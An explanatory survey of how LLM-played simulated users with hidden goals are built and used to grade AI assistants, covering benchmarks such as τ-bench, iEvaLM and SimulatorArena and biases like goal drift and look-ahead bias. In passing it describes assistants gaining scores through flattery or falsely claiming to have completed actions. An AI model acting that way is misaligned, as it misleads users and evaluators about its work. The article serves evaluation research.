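# Simulated users with hidden goals as graders of AI assistants

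## What is a simulated user with a hidden goal, and why let it grade?

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use simulated users to test assistants on tasks that take several messages, such as booking a flight, tutoring a student or drafting a letter. They write a goal into the simulator's instructions, which describes what the user wants and the constraints and preferences a good result must respect. The goal is hidden from the assistant, which has to ask or infer what matters to the user. After the conversation, a rater gives a verdict, either pass/fail or a score, on whether the assistant met the goal. The rater may be the simulated user itself, a second language model, a person or code.

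*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares simulated users with real ones, formally defines three roles: a simulator $\pi_u$, an assistant $\pi_a$ and a rater $\pi_r$. At each turn, the simulator writes a message based on the user's information $I_u$, the user's writing style $S_u$ and the conversation so far. The assistant replies based on its own information $I_a$, the same conversation and the new message. After the conversation, the rater scores either the whole exchange or an outcome taken from it, such as the finished document.

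The test depends on the difference between $I_u$ and $I_a$, which Dou and colleagues call information asymmetry. An assistant that had all of the user's information could complete the task without talking to the user, so the conversation would not test anything. The user's information varies with the task. In maths tutoring it is mostly how well the student understands each concept, while in document writing it is background facts and preferences, including details such as the greeting and sign-off of an email. Real users rarely state all of this at the start, and they give many of their instructions along the way.

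Some of those instructions may not exist at the start. In *Conversational Information Seeking*, Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023) list letting users reveal or discover their need as one of the marks of a conversational system. A goal written in advance works well for simulating users who reveal a need, but poorly for simulating users who discover one, because a simulated user with complete instructions has nothing left to learn about what it wants.

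### An invented example

Suppose a simulated user opens with "book a table for Friday". Its hidden goal is a quiet room, step-free access, a start after eight, and a bill under 40 pounds.

Assistant A asks what time would suit, how much the user wants to spend, whether anyone has access needs and whether noise matters. It then books a restaurant that meets all four requirements. Assistant B immediately books a popular restaurant for half past eight. The restaurant has a set menu at 35 pounds, is up a flight of stairs and next to a live band, and meets two of the four requirements.

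A grader who sees only the request has to pass both assistants, since both found a table for Friday, and might prefer B for its speed. A grader who knows the goal gives A four out of four and B two out of four, or passes A and fails B if every part is compulsory. If the user had listed all four requirements in the first message, B could have searched for them and might have tied with A. So the hidden goal makes the test sensitive to one skill, finding out what the first message left out.

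The example also shows why the simulated user is a natural candidate for grader. It has the goal in its instructions, and it took part in the conversation. A real customer would need no other judge, because the customer is the authority on whether the evening suited them. A simulated user doesn't experience the evening and lacks that authority, so its verdict is useful only to the extent that it matches the one a person with the same wishes would have given.

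### From satisfaction surveys to language models

Researchers were assigning goals to test users, and keeping those goals from the system, long before language models could hold a conversation. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to evaluate spoken dialogue systems such as a telephone service for train times. The users are people, and each works through a scenario, for instance to find an evening train from Torino to Milano. The evaluators hold a key with the correct values for that scenario. They measure task success by how often the values exchanged in the dialogues agree with the key, corrected for chance:

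$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Here $P(A)$ is the observed share of agreement and $P(E)$ the share that chance alone would produce. Against success they set costs $c_i$, such as the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The function $\mathcal{N}$ puts all the measures on a common scale. The weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ come from a regression on users' satisfaction ratings, so those ratings determine how much success counts relative to effort.

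Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with made-up figures for sixteen users of two train services. One service was better at the task, with a mean $\kappa$ of 0.83 against 0.66. But its dialogues contained 27 repair utterances on average against about 10, and its users rated their satisfaction at 2 against 3.5. The fitted weights were 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, so the less accurate service scored higher overall, though with so few users the difference was only a trend (p < 0.07). The example shows how a count of requirements met and users' own verdicts can rank two services in opposite orders.

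Once the weights are fixed, the formula predicts ratings, so the evaluators no longer need to collect them. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a formula to other systems or tasks without further tests. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), later experiments with three systems confirmed that the framework can predict ratings but showed that it cannot distinguish between groups of users.

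PARADISE automated the grading but still needed human users. Ten years later, *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, replaced the human user with a program. (A POMDP is a model of decisions under uncertainty; the system keeps a probability for each thing the user may have meant.) Some earlier, simpler simulators predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone, which made the simulated users incoherent, according to *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016). Schatzmann and colleagues gave their simulator a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints, such as a central bar that serves beer, and requests, such as its name, address and phone number. The agenda is a stack of things still to say. The program turns each constraint into a statement and each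 request into a question, puts a goodbye at the bottom and works down from the top. If the system mishears and offers a wine bar, the program puts a correction on top of the stack. If the system asks about price, which the original goal did not mention, the program adds "cheap" to the stack and can also add it to the goal as a new constraint.

They trained a dialogue system against this program, giving it 20 points for a successful conversation and deducting one point for every turn. Performance levelled off after roughly 25,000 simulated dialogues. Forty people then tried the system on assigned tasks. In 145 of 160 dialogues, it recommended a venue that met every constraint, even though the word error rate was close to 30%. So a rather crude simulated user was good enough to train a system that worked for people. However, the domain was narrow, and success could be judged by checking a venue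 against a list.

In a companion paper, *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young tried to learn the simulator's behaviour from recorded conversations. This was difficult because the recordings contain what people said but not their goals or agendas, which have to be inferred. Anyone who builds a simulated user from a real person's conversation today has the same problem.

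Agenda-based simulators need a task that breaks down into slots to fill. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) calls them infeasible for more complex tasks that have no explicit agenda. They were also used mainly for training. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, observe that dialogue researchers used simulation much less for evaluation, and then only with simple measures such as the success rate.

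Language models changed this from about 2023, when researchers began to use them as simulated users in tests of tool use, and soon afterwards of flight booking and medical consultations. A developer can now describe a goal in a paragraph of ordinary prose. The model writes whole sentences, handles questions that nobody anticipated and can give an opinion on the result, which a stack of dialogue moves cannot. However, the developer loses the agenda-based program's guarantee that a constraint stays on the stack until the program states it or removes it as irrelevant. A language model may forget the constraint, reveal it in the first message or drop it when the assistant pushes back. This is perhaps why the agenda has returned, for instance in *ARGUS* (2026), which its title describes as an agenda-driven framework for reliable user simulation.

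### Why replace people at all

The plainest reason is money. Dou and colleagues report that a conversation with a human participant cost 5.33 dollars in maths tutoring and 6.50 dollars in document writing. With their profile-based simulator, a language model with a description of a particular person's habits or preferences in its prompt, the same conversations cost 0.09 and 0.10 dollars. That is a ratio of about sixty to one. (An appendix puts the pay for a tutoring task at 7.50 dollars, which would widen the gap.)

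They then tested each of 18 assistants on 50 maths problems and 51 document topics, a total of 1,818 conversations. At the prices above, these would have cost nearly $11,000 with people and about $170 with simulators. The human conversations in the benchmark lasted more than 20 minutes on average, so people would have needed about 600 hours to complete all 1,818.

The price per conversation doesn't include the cost of finding a simulator worth using. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on human conversations, including pilot studies and fees, and about $50,000 on language model calls across all their experiments. They also drew the simulated users' profiles from the human conversations, so the simulation depended on collecting that expensive data first. The savings come when a team reuses the same simulated users to test later assistants.

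The other reason to let a simulated user grade is that it can be reused, and for a researcher this may be the better reason. Balog and Zhai compare the alternatives. A study with people gives the most faithful picture of how users interact with a system, but nobody can repeat it exactly, because people approach a task differently the second time. That makes it hard to compare today's assistant with one that appears next year. Tests on a product's live users reach many more people, but they are also unrepeatable, and a poor system may drive customers away. A fixed set of questions with model answers can be repeated exactly, but it does not suit conversations, where the user's next message depends on the assistant's last one. A simulated user can respond to each assistant and still start from the same goal every time.

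### What has to hold for the verdict to be trusted

A ten-cent verdict is worth its price only if it is similar to the verdict it replaces. Three conditions must hold for that, and the restaurant booking shows how each can fail.

The simulated user must keep its goal throughout the conversation without giving it away. If it drops the step-free access requirement, Assistant B gets credit despite having missed that requirement. Assistant A gets no credit for its questions if the simulated user lists all four requirements in its first message.

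The simulator also has to behave like a real user. Real diners may answer two questions and ignore the third, or lose patience after the fourth and book elsewhere. A simulated diner who answers every question fully and politely makes A's method look better than it would be with real customers.

Finally, the simulator, or whichever rater gives the verdict, has to judge as a user would. A rater that accepts any confirmed booking will pass B, while one that fails an otherwise perfect restaurant because the bill came to £40.50 may be stricter than most diners.

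Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They check whether each simulated conversation preserves the goal, constraints and persona of the particular user it represents, whether simulated users as a group show the same patterns of interaction as real ones, and whether the simulated conversations produce a correct ranking of assistants. Each condition needs its own evidence, because a simulator can meet one and fail another. A simulated user may sound natural and still approve broken work, and none of the six simulators they compared was best on all three counts.

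Evidence on judging usually comes as a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how similarly two sets of scores order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that people rank five assistants from best to worst and that simulated users produce the same list with the second and third places exchanged. Spearman's rho, the commonest version, works from the difference $d$ between each item's two ranks:

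$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

Kendall's tau is based on pairs instead. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order on both lists and one is not, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Both measures ignore the level of the scores. If simulated users rate every assistant two points higher than people do, the order is unchanged and the correlation is 1. Often this does no harm. Balog and Zhai point out that evaluators mostly want to know which of two systems is better, and that this is easier to simulate well than how useful a system is. A correct ranking is enough for a restaurant chain choosing between Assistant A and Assistant B. But if the chain wants to know how many of its customers will arrive to find stairs in their way, it needs a success rate that holds for people, which a rank correlation doesn't provide.

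## How is such an evaluation built, and who gives the verdict?

Before the test begins, the evaluators choose the simulated user's goal, how it opens the conversation, how long the conversation may last and who judges the result. These choices affect the assistant's score. Published tests differ on all of them, so two success rates for the same assistant may measure quite different things.

### One run from start to finish

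A run starts with a goal, which Zhou, Hsu and colleagues take from recorded sessions in which people worked with an assistant to build web apps, games and other files. A language model reads each session and writes a profile of the person that covers what they want to build, their constraints and preferences, their manner, and what would make them stop.

Next, the evaluators write the simulator's instructions. In *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) needed only a few sentences for iEvaLM, their test of systems that recommend films and other items in conversation. The simulator plays a person looking for a recommendation and receives the title of a target item. It must accept the target if the system proposes it, and refuse any other item while giving some information about the target. It also gives such information when the system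 asks what it likes, but it may never state the title. In *IQA-EVAL*, a test of question answering, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) divide the instructions into a role (a human), a task (choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question) and a procedure (ask the assistant one sub-question per turn).

The opening message determines how much the assistant still has to find out. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues reuse the real person's first message and attach the same files, so every assistant starts from the same point. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional-support assistants, generates the first message with a separate prompt that tells the model to speak tentatively and hold back most of the situation. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding assistants, varies the opening systematically. The simulated user reports a problem clearly or vaguely and takes one of four approaches to its cause, including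 offering no diagnosis, a correct guess or a plausible but mistaken one.

From then on the two models alternate. At each turn Wang and colleagues append the conversation so far to the instructions and have the simulator write the next user message. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also show the simulator the contents of text files in the workspace and summaries of tool errors, because otherwise it would have only the assistant's account of what was built. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing customer-facing assistants, lets the simulated user click and type on the actual web page like a visitor, or call a tool, for instance to look up an order. Some of these tools are mock-ups that return prepared data and realistic error messages, so a test cancellation does not affect a real database.

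The evaluators can also change the simulator's instructions during the conversation. In TEA-Bench, a module checks each of the assistant's replies for invented facts or advice. If it finds any, a prompt tells the simulator to express doubt or confusion in its next message. The simulated user can therefore react to errors that its own model might miss, but its doubts are only as reliable as the module's checks.

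Every test needs a rule for ending the conversation. In iEvaLM, it ends when the system recommends the target or after five rounds. Li and colleagues let the simulator continue until it settles on an answer. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues let it stop at any point, up to a cap of 30 user messages. The cap can affect the score. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to five, ChatGPT's results in free conversation rose steeply up to the third round and little after that, so the same system would have looked much worse with a cap of one round.

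The rater then gives its verdict. A single conversation is weak evidence because the same two models with the same goal may talk differently next time, so Li and colleagues average the ratings from several runs. Evaluators also average over many goals, and the result describes the assistant's performance on that particular set of goals.

### Where the goals come from

The most direct method is to write the goals by hand. Lu and colleagues design theirs to cover everything the assistant is supposed to do. For a customer-service assistant on an education platform, one such goal is a student's wish to reschedule an exam less than an hour before it starts. This request might be rare in real traffic, but a developer would still want to know how the assistant handles it. However, goals chosen for coverage don't appear in the same proportions as in real use, so the average score across them doesn't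 estimate how often customers will be satisfied. UserSWE partly addresses this problem by using records of real coding sessions to set how often each of its hand-written personas appears and how it moves from one state to another.

A second source of goals is an existing data set in which each conversation already has a right answer. iEvaLM uses two collections of recorded conversations, ReDial with about 10,000 on films and OpenDialKG with about 13,800 on films, books, sports and music. The item marked as correct becomes the simulated user's target. This supplies thousands of goals with almost no work, and a program can check whether the assistant found the item. But a simulated user with a single title as its target behaves like someone who has already chosen a film and wants the system to guess it. In one conversation, a person asks for films for a night with friends, and the marked answer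 is *Black Panther*. ChatGPT proposed ten films, mostly comedies, which many people would have considered a decent list. Under iEvaLM's rules, a simulated user with that target has to refuse all ten.

Evaluators can also have a language model invent the user. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts with three character keywords, three sentences that the person might say to friends and an age, all drawn at random from prepared lists. A model expands these into a persona with a name, an occupation, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking. The model then receives a theme and a hidden intention, also drawn from lists, and writes the event that led to the conversation. This method can produce as many users as the budget allows, in combinations that no data set contains. However, there is no real person to compare each user with, so if the model writes a suspicious 50-year-old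 as a caricature, nothing in the procedure corrects it.

Extracting the goal from a real session avoids this, because a real person had that goal. One user in the sessions of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues wanted a Windows program that draws a crosshair over a computer game. The user complained about having to edit files and reported faults in short, casual messages. The extracted profile describes a gamer without coding experience who wants to change all settings through a graphical interface and will be satisfied when the program works without file editing, adapts its colour and keeps track of the game. This profile is specific and believable, and few benchmark designers would have thought of it.

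The profile extracted from a recorded session may attribute to the user what came from the assistant. Another recorded user was building a voice assistant and asked for accurate speech models that run on an ordinary processor. The assistant in that session proposed faster-whisper and Kokoro-82M, and the extracted profile lists both as the user's requirements. A new assistant that picks two other good models will therefore fail to meet requirements that the user never set.

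### Traits that the old assistant caused

The same confusion can affect the user's temperament, where it is harder to spot. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common way to train simulators. Researchers first collect conversations between users and an assistant already in service. An automatic annotator then reads each complete conversation and labels the user. Finally, the researchers train a model to predict each of the user's messages from the label and the conversation up to that point.

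Suppose a customer tries to book a flight, the assistant gives useless answers, and the customer becomes angry. The annotator reads the whole log and writes "easily frustrated". In the next test, a simulated customer with this label becomes angry even though a much better assistant answers everything correctly. The label treats the original customer's reaction to a bad assistant as a personality trait. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the label contains information about replies the assistant had not yet given when the user wrote the earlier messages.

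They show the size of the error with a small example. A user makes a vague request and the assistant recommends one of two items. Users buy item 1 in 80% of cases when it is recommended, and item 0 in 20%. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of all recorded conversations ended in a purchase, and the annotator labelled those users as buyers. The new assistant always recommends item 1 and would sell to 80% of real users. But the simulation still draws its users from the recorded conversations, so half are labelled as buyers, and each acts according to its label. The new assistant's simulated success rate is therefore 50%, the same as the old one's.

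The general result has the same form. Take a conversation $\tau$ of $T$ turns with whichever assistant is under test. Let $P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)$ be its probability with simulated users and $P_{\text{real}}(\tau)$ its probability with real ones. Let $b_t$ be the probability of the label just before the assistant's reply at turn $t$, and $c_t$ the probability just after it, both worked out from the conversations with the old assistant. Then, on average over the labels $z$ that the annotator might give to $\tau$,

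$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{real}}(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{b_1}{c_1}\times\frac{b_2}{c_2}\times\dots\times\frac{b_T}{c_T}\right]$$

If the assistant's replies did not affect the label, every factor on the right is 1 and the simulation is accurate. In the example, a purchase after item 1 has a factor of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the simulation produces too few such purchases. A refusal after item 1 has a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the simulation produces far too many such refusals.

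A second problem is that the bias is harder to correct in long conversations. To correct it, an evaluator might weight each simulated conversation by how much more or less likely its user messages would have been with a real user. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the old and new assistants differ enough to give these weights a variance of at least $\eta$ at each turn, the variance over $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this lower bound is about 1.6 after ten turns and about 16 after thirty. A few conversations would then dominate any corrected average.

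These proofs concern simulators trained on such labels. A general-purpose model that only reads a profile in its prompt has not learned to reproduce the old conversations, so the exact factors may not apply to it. It still makes the same basic mistake, because a model that reads "distrusts the assistant and keeps asking for corrections" will tend to do that whatever the new assistant delivers. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately wrote this kind of dissatisfaction into their profiles, the agreement between the simulated ranking of assistants and their reference ranking fell by 0.06.

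Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. One is to describe the user only by what was fixed before the conversation, such as demographics or an intention stated at the outset. Another is to replace the fixed label with a state, such as the user's current mood, which the simulator regenerates at each turn from the conversation so far. The last is to give the simulator information about how the new assistant behaves. An evaluator can combine the first two. To test how an assistant calms people down, for example, they could specify a starting mood and a rule for how quickly it changes, and have the simulator generate the rest from the conversation.

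This gives the evaluator less control. With a fixed label, the evaluator can specify a hundred angry customers, whereas a customer with little patience may never become angry if the assistant is good, which is the right outcome for a fair test. Phrasing the label as a character trait also isn't enough. "Easily frustrated" sounds like a trait the customer had before the conversation, but if the annotator inferred it from the complete log, the label still reflects the old assistant's behavior.

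### When the simulated user rates the assistant

The simplest way to get a verdict is to ask the model that played the user. In IQA-EVAL, the model first converses with the assistant about a multiple-choice question. It then receives a new prompt with the question, the conversation and definitions of the scales, and rates the assistant's fluency and helpfulness from 1 to 5. Helpfulness means how useful the assistant was compared with not having one. Li and colleagues can also give the model a persona, which changes both prompts. For example, a user who wants only the critical information asks for it during the conversation, then rates the assistant on whether its answers were short and direct.

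The goal in this test is hardly hidden. Because the assistants respond only to the latest message, the instructions require the simulated user to put all the necessary information, including the question and the answer options, into what it asks. The ratings therefore reflect the quality of the help and barely reflect the assistant's skill at finding out what the user wants.

This kind of rater has the goal and the whole conversation, but it may also have too much knowledge of the subject. In the human data that Li and colleagues used, people working with TextBabbage, a weak assistant by today's standards, answered 52% of the questions correctly. When GPT-4 simulated the user with the same assistant, it answered 83% correctly but rated TextBabbage 2.3 for helpfulness, where people had given it 3.84. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low ratings to inaccurate and repetitive replies. That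 may be true, but the same replies would also have been less useful to a user that could answer most of the questions alone than to people who knew less.

Zhang and colleagues collect the verdict throughout the conversation instead of at the end. Their simulated users seek emotional support. Each has a persona, a background story, an open reason for starting the conversation and a hidden intention, which may be only to vent or to get help with a moral dilemma without being judged. Each also starts with a numerical emotion score.

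After each reply from the assistant, the model playing the user goes through two chains of reasoning. It first estimates how the reply would change this person's feelings, given the persona and the hidden intention, and updates the score. It then works out what the person would write next in that state. The assistant receives only the written message, while the evaluators keep a record of the reasoning and the score, and the final score is the verdict. The model only has to estimate what a person would feel, so the method doesn't depend on whether the model itself feels anything, despite the word "sentient" in the name.

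Zhang and colleagues ran 18 assistants through 100 such scenarios. Average scores ranged from 19.1 for Qwen2.5-72B to 79.9 for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The researchers also counted conversations that ended above 100 as successes and those that ended below 10 as failures. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same average, 53.7 and 54.8, but DeepSeek-R1 had 31 successes and 28 failures, while Claude had 19 and 24. DeepSeek-R1 was more often very good or very bad, which matters a great deal if the users are people in distress.

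An evaluator can see which reply raised or lowered the score and read the stated reason. But the score depends on text that a model wrote before the conversation began, including the character's background story and a set of rules for how the character reacts to different kinds of reply. An assistant that suits those rules scores well, whether or not they are true of people. Zhang and colleagues had four different models play the user, and the resulting rankings of ten assistants had correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, so the verdict is fairly stable across models. This is weaker evidence that people would agree, because models trained on similar text may share the same ideas about emotional support.

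When one model both plays the user and rates the assistant, a mistake it makes in the conversation can also affect its verdict. If the simulated diner from the restaurant example forgets about step-free access while talking, it will probably forget it while rating too. When the simulated user reports its feelings, an assistant could also raise its score through flattery, by agreeing with everything even where a good friend would object.

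In iEvaLM, Wang and colleagues give their simulated user much less discretion. It only accepts or refuses recommendations according to the rule about the target, and gives no ratings. A program then computes recall, the share of target items that appear in the system's recommendations. ChatGPT, combined with a model that matches its output to items in the data set, included the target in its ten recommendations in 17.4% of cases when it had to continue a fixed ReDial conversation. When it could talk freely with the simulated user, the figure was 44%. Part of this gain comes from being able to ask questions, and part may come from the simulated user describing the target too precisely.

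Recall doesn't measure how well a system explains its choices, so a language model, given a separate prompt, scores the last explanation 0, 1 or 2 for persuasiveness. This model, too, is given the target, and it must give a 2 if the explanation mentions it. Otherwise, it compares the recommended items with the target. A system that happens to name the right film therefore gets the top score, however poor its explanation.

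### When another model reads the transcript

Evaluators can give the finished conversation to a model that took no part in it. In VISTA, the simulated user talks to the assistant through the website's chat window until it ends the conversation or runs out of turns. The toolkit then extracts the chat text. A judge model scores each of the assistant's replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, coherence, verbosity, relevance and faithfulness, and gives a short reason for each score. A second model reads the conversation and these scores, and merges the reasons into a list of distinct failures.

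Lu and colleagues tried this on a shopping assistant that can look up products and customers, cancel orders and process returns, and on the assistant for the education platform. They use the number of distinct failures mainly to judge the simulated user, because they consider a simulator more useful if it exposes more of an assistant's faults. A developer would be at least as interested in the list of failures, to know what to fix.

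A separate judge did not play the customer, so its verdict is not influenced by having been satisfied or dissatisfied in that role, and it can notice faults that the simulated user overlooked. But it sees only what the evaluators give it. From the chat text alone, it can't tell whether an assistant that wrote "I have cancelled your order" really did so. Without the hidden goal, it would also pass Assistant B in the restaurant example. With the goal, it can check all four requirements, but it might mark the assistant down for missing something that the simulated user never mentioned and would have concealed if asked.

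The failure count gives a wordy reply the same weight as a wrong refund, although a customer would mind the wrong refund much more. It also partly reflects how talkative the simulated user was, because a longer conversation gives the judge more replies in which to find fault.

### When a program checks the result

In some tests, neither a simulated nor a real user judges the assistant. The best-known example is τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants for an airline and a shop. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), who had people take the simulated user's place in this test, describe how it works in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Each task consists of an instruction with the customer's goal and constraints, a database, and a set of policies that the assistant has to follow. In one task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The simulated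 user presents the request, and the assistant uses tools to search and change the database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in to decide whether the assistant passes.

The program checks only the outcome and ignores the conversation, so it avoids the errors of a model acting as judge. A polite tone does not affect the verdict, the same outcome always gets the same verdict, and an assistant that only claims to have booked the flight fails. For the same reason, the program works only where someone can write down the correct outcome in advance as database entries. It could confirm that the table in the restaurant example is for Friday after eight, but it could check whether the room is quiet only if the database had a field for noise.

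Zhou, Sun and colleagues point out that such a check may accept only one of several good solutions to a customer's problem, and that it gives the same pass to an assistant that completed a request and to one that correctly refused because the company's policy forbade it. When the researchers asked people about the outcome, the researchers offered five possible answers, including one for a refusal on policy grounds. Where a refusal is correct, the right final state may be an unchanged database. A program that checks only the database would then also pass an assistant that did nothing because it misunderstood the customer.

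The check also does not show who made a mistake. If the simulated customer asks for the wrong date, the assistant books the wrong date and fails, although a human supervisor would say it did its job. This matters more in τ²-bench, where, as Lu and colleagues describe it, the simulated user also has tools and acts on the same environment as the assistant. The final state then depends on what both did. According to Zhou, Sun and colleagues, later audits also found problems with both the tasks and the scoring in the version of τ-bench they used.

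### When the evaluators count the user's reactions

People who work with an assistant seldom rate it, but they do react to it. They approve a draft, ask for more, complain about an error or leave. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues turn these reactions into a score, so the simulated user doesn't need to answer any question about its satisfaction. After the conversation, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reads each user message after the opening one and labels it as accept, extend, correct, redirect or reject. The end of the session counts as a stop. If $A$, $S$, $C$ and $R$ are the numbers of acceptances, stops, corrections and rejections in a conversation, its total is

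$$s = (A + S) - (C + R)$$

A message that extends or redirects the task counts as zero. To compare assistants, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues add up the reaction scores from all of an assistant's conversations and divide by the number of labels, including the stops.

For example, an assistant might have two conversations. In the first, the user accepts the work at once and stops. The second has three acceptances, two extensions, six corrections and one rejection before the user stops.

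| | Accept | Extend | Correct | Reject | Stop | Total $s$ | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Long conversation | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 13 | −0.23 |
| Both together | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 15 | −0.07 |

The assistant gets −0.07 because the evaluators add up the reactions first instead of averaging the two scores, which would give 0.38. This method gives long conversations more weight than short ones, so a single difficult project can outweigh several quick successes.

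The model that labels the messages judges only the user's side of the conversation, so its labels depend on the simulated user having checked the work properly, which doesn't always happen. In one session, a user wanted a complete package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed the session with two assistants. One produced both images as files. The other wrote only prompts for the user to paste into an image generator, and its workspace was empty at the end. The simulated user called both results perfect, so a count of reactions records an acceptance in both cases.

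The plus sign in front of the stops is also questionable, because it can give an assistant that loses its user a higher score than one that satisfies its user. A user who asks for one correction, doesn't get it and leaves annoyed has a total of 1 − 1 = 0, and a score of 0. A patient user who asks for three corrections, gets them, accepts the result and stops has a total of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and a score of −0.2.

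How often this happens depends on whether the users are simulated or real. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones whose purchase decisions were recorded. The simulators roughly matched the engagement of customers who ended up buying. Real customers who did not buy became curt, stalled or stopped answering, but their simulated counterparts kept cooperating. A simulated user who stops is therefore less likely to have walked out than a real person who stops. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues get their reference ranking by applying the same count to real sessions, where a plus one can mean that the customer gave up.

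## Does the simulated user keep its goal, and how much of it leaks?

Most of these verdicts compare the assistant's work with a goal that the evaluators wrote before the conversation. The comparison is fair only if the simulated user pursued that goal, and it tests the assistant's questions only if the user did not give the goal away. Language models playing the user both stray from the goal and give it away, and fixing one problem can make the other worse.

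### When the simulated user changes what it wants

Goal drift happens when a simulated user departs from its assigned goal or constraints during the conversation. Not every change is a fault, because real people also change their minds, as when a diner hears that Friday is full and settles for Saturday. Schatzmann and colleagues' agenda-based program could also add a constraint midway, but it stored the new constraint in the goal, so the evaluators knew what to check. When a language model drops a constraint, there is no such record, and the rater keeps using the old goal.

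When a simulated user loses part of its goal, the effect on the assistant's score depends on the rater. Suppose a simulated diner's instructions require step-free access, but the diner says no when Assistant A asks whether anyone has access needs. If A then books a table upstairs, a judge with the original goal marks it down. If the diner is the rater and has permanently lost the constraint, it passes A and every other assistant that does the same.

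According to Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, ARGUS and Jain and Sandhu's *UserProxyBench* (2026) highlight several faults in simulated users. Some violate their goal or a constraint, or end the conversation too soon. Others confirm a result without evidence, describe things they have not observed, or claim to have done things they never did. False claims of action matter most when the user has to carry out part of the task. If a support assistant asks a simulated customer to restart the phone and the customer falsely says it has, the assistant goes on to look for a fault that a restart would have fixed. *UserProxyBench* therefore checks separately whether simulated users carry out their tool actions in its telecom tasks.

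Zhou, Hsu and colleagues point out that averages over many conversations can hide such faults. If two simulated customers swapped goals, the average message length and the number of complaints might not change, but the verdicts on both conversations would be worthless.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues publish a conversation from τ-bench, the customer-service test, in which a simulated user gives way easily. The customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the assistant has trouble finding the reservation. A human playing the customer rejects the wrong trip, mistakenly gives the number of another wrong trip, and refuses the change when the assistant asks for confirmation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, learns that the reservation it named is a round trip between Seattle and Dallas. It apologises and asks for help finding the Chicago trip, but in the same message tells the assistant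 to add three bags to the Seattle trip. Zhou, Sun and colleagues present this as excessive cooperation. Unless the instructions called for bags on that trip, it is also goal drift, because the customer has approved a change to a trip it did not ask about.

People who play a customer for a study also stray from their instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether the participants in their human conversations had followed the task and the character, avoided inventing facts, and answered the survey with care. To test this screening, one of the researchers labelled 51 conversations by hand and failed 11, though some may have failed because of their survey answers. The researchers kept only the conversations that passed. Their human baseline therefore consists of people who played the part reasonably well, a stricter standard than the average paid participant would meet.

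A simulator is more likely to make a mistake when its goal has many parts. If it handles each requirement correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four of the diner's requirements right in 81% of conversations. With ten requirements, it gets them all right in 60%. The detailed profiles that make a simulated user believable also make mistakes more likely, because they contain more details to get right.

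### Holding the simulator to its goal

One remedy is to track what the simulated user has said instead of relying on the simulator's memory. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, split each goal into pieces of information. After every turn, a second language model records which pieces the user has stated. If the simulator tries to end the conversation early, this tracker makes sure the user states the remaining pieces. Another model blocks the ending while the assistant still has to act or is waiting for a confirmation. When the conversation is over, GPT-4o-mini checks whether the user has communicated everything essential. If not, the researchers discard the conversation and generate new ones until one passes.

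The tracker protects against omissions, but it helps less when a user states a requirement and later abandons it. For example, a simulated diner might ask for step-free access in the second message and accept a table upstairs in the fifth. The tracker has nothing to add, because the diner has already communicated the whole goal.

Discarding conversations can also remove evidence about the assistant. An assistant that asks confusing questions may cause the simulated user to lose track of its goal, and a new run replaces that conversation with one where the user kept track. The success rate then covers only conversations in which the user conveyed everything it was supposed to. Evaluators could report how many conversations they regenerated for each assistant, which would show whether some assistants had more discarded than others.

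Researchers can also train the simulator to keep its goal. Shim and colleagues describe a method by Mehri and colleagues (2025) that first trains the simulator on examples, then rewards it when a language model judges that it has kept to its goal. Shim and colleagues object that work on keeping simulators to their goals relies heavily on language models as judges. The objection is reasonable, since a judge may miss the same things as the simulator, but it also applies to their own final check.

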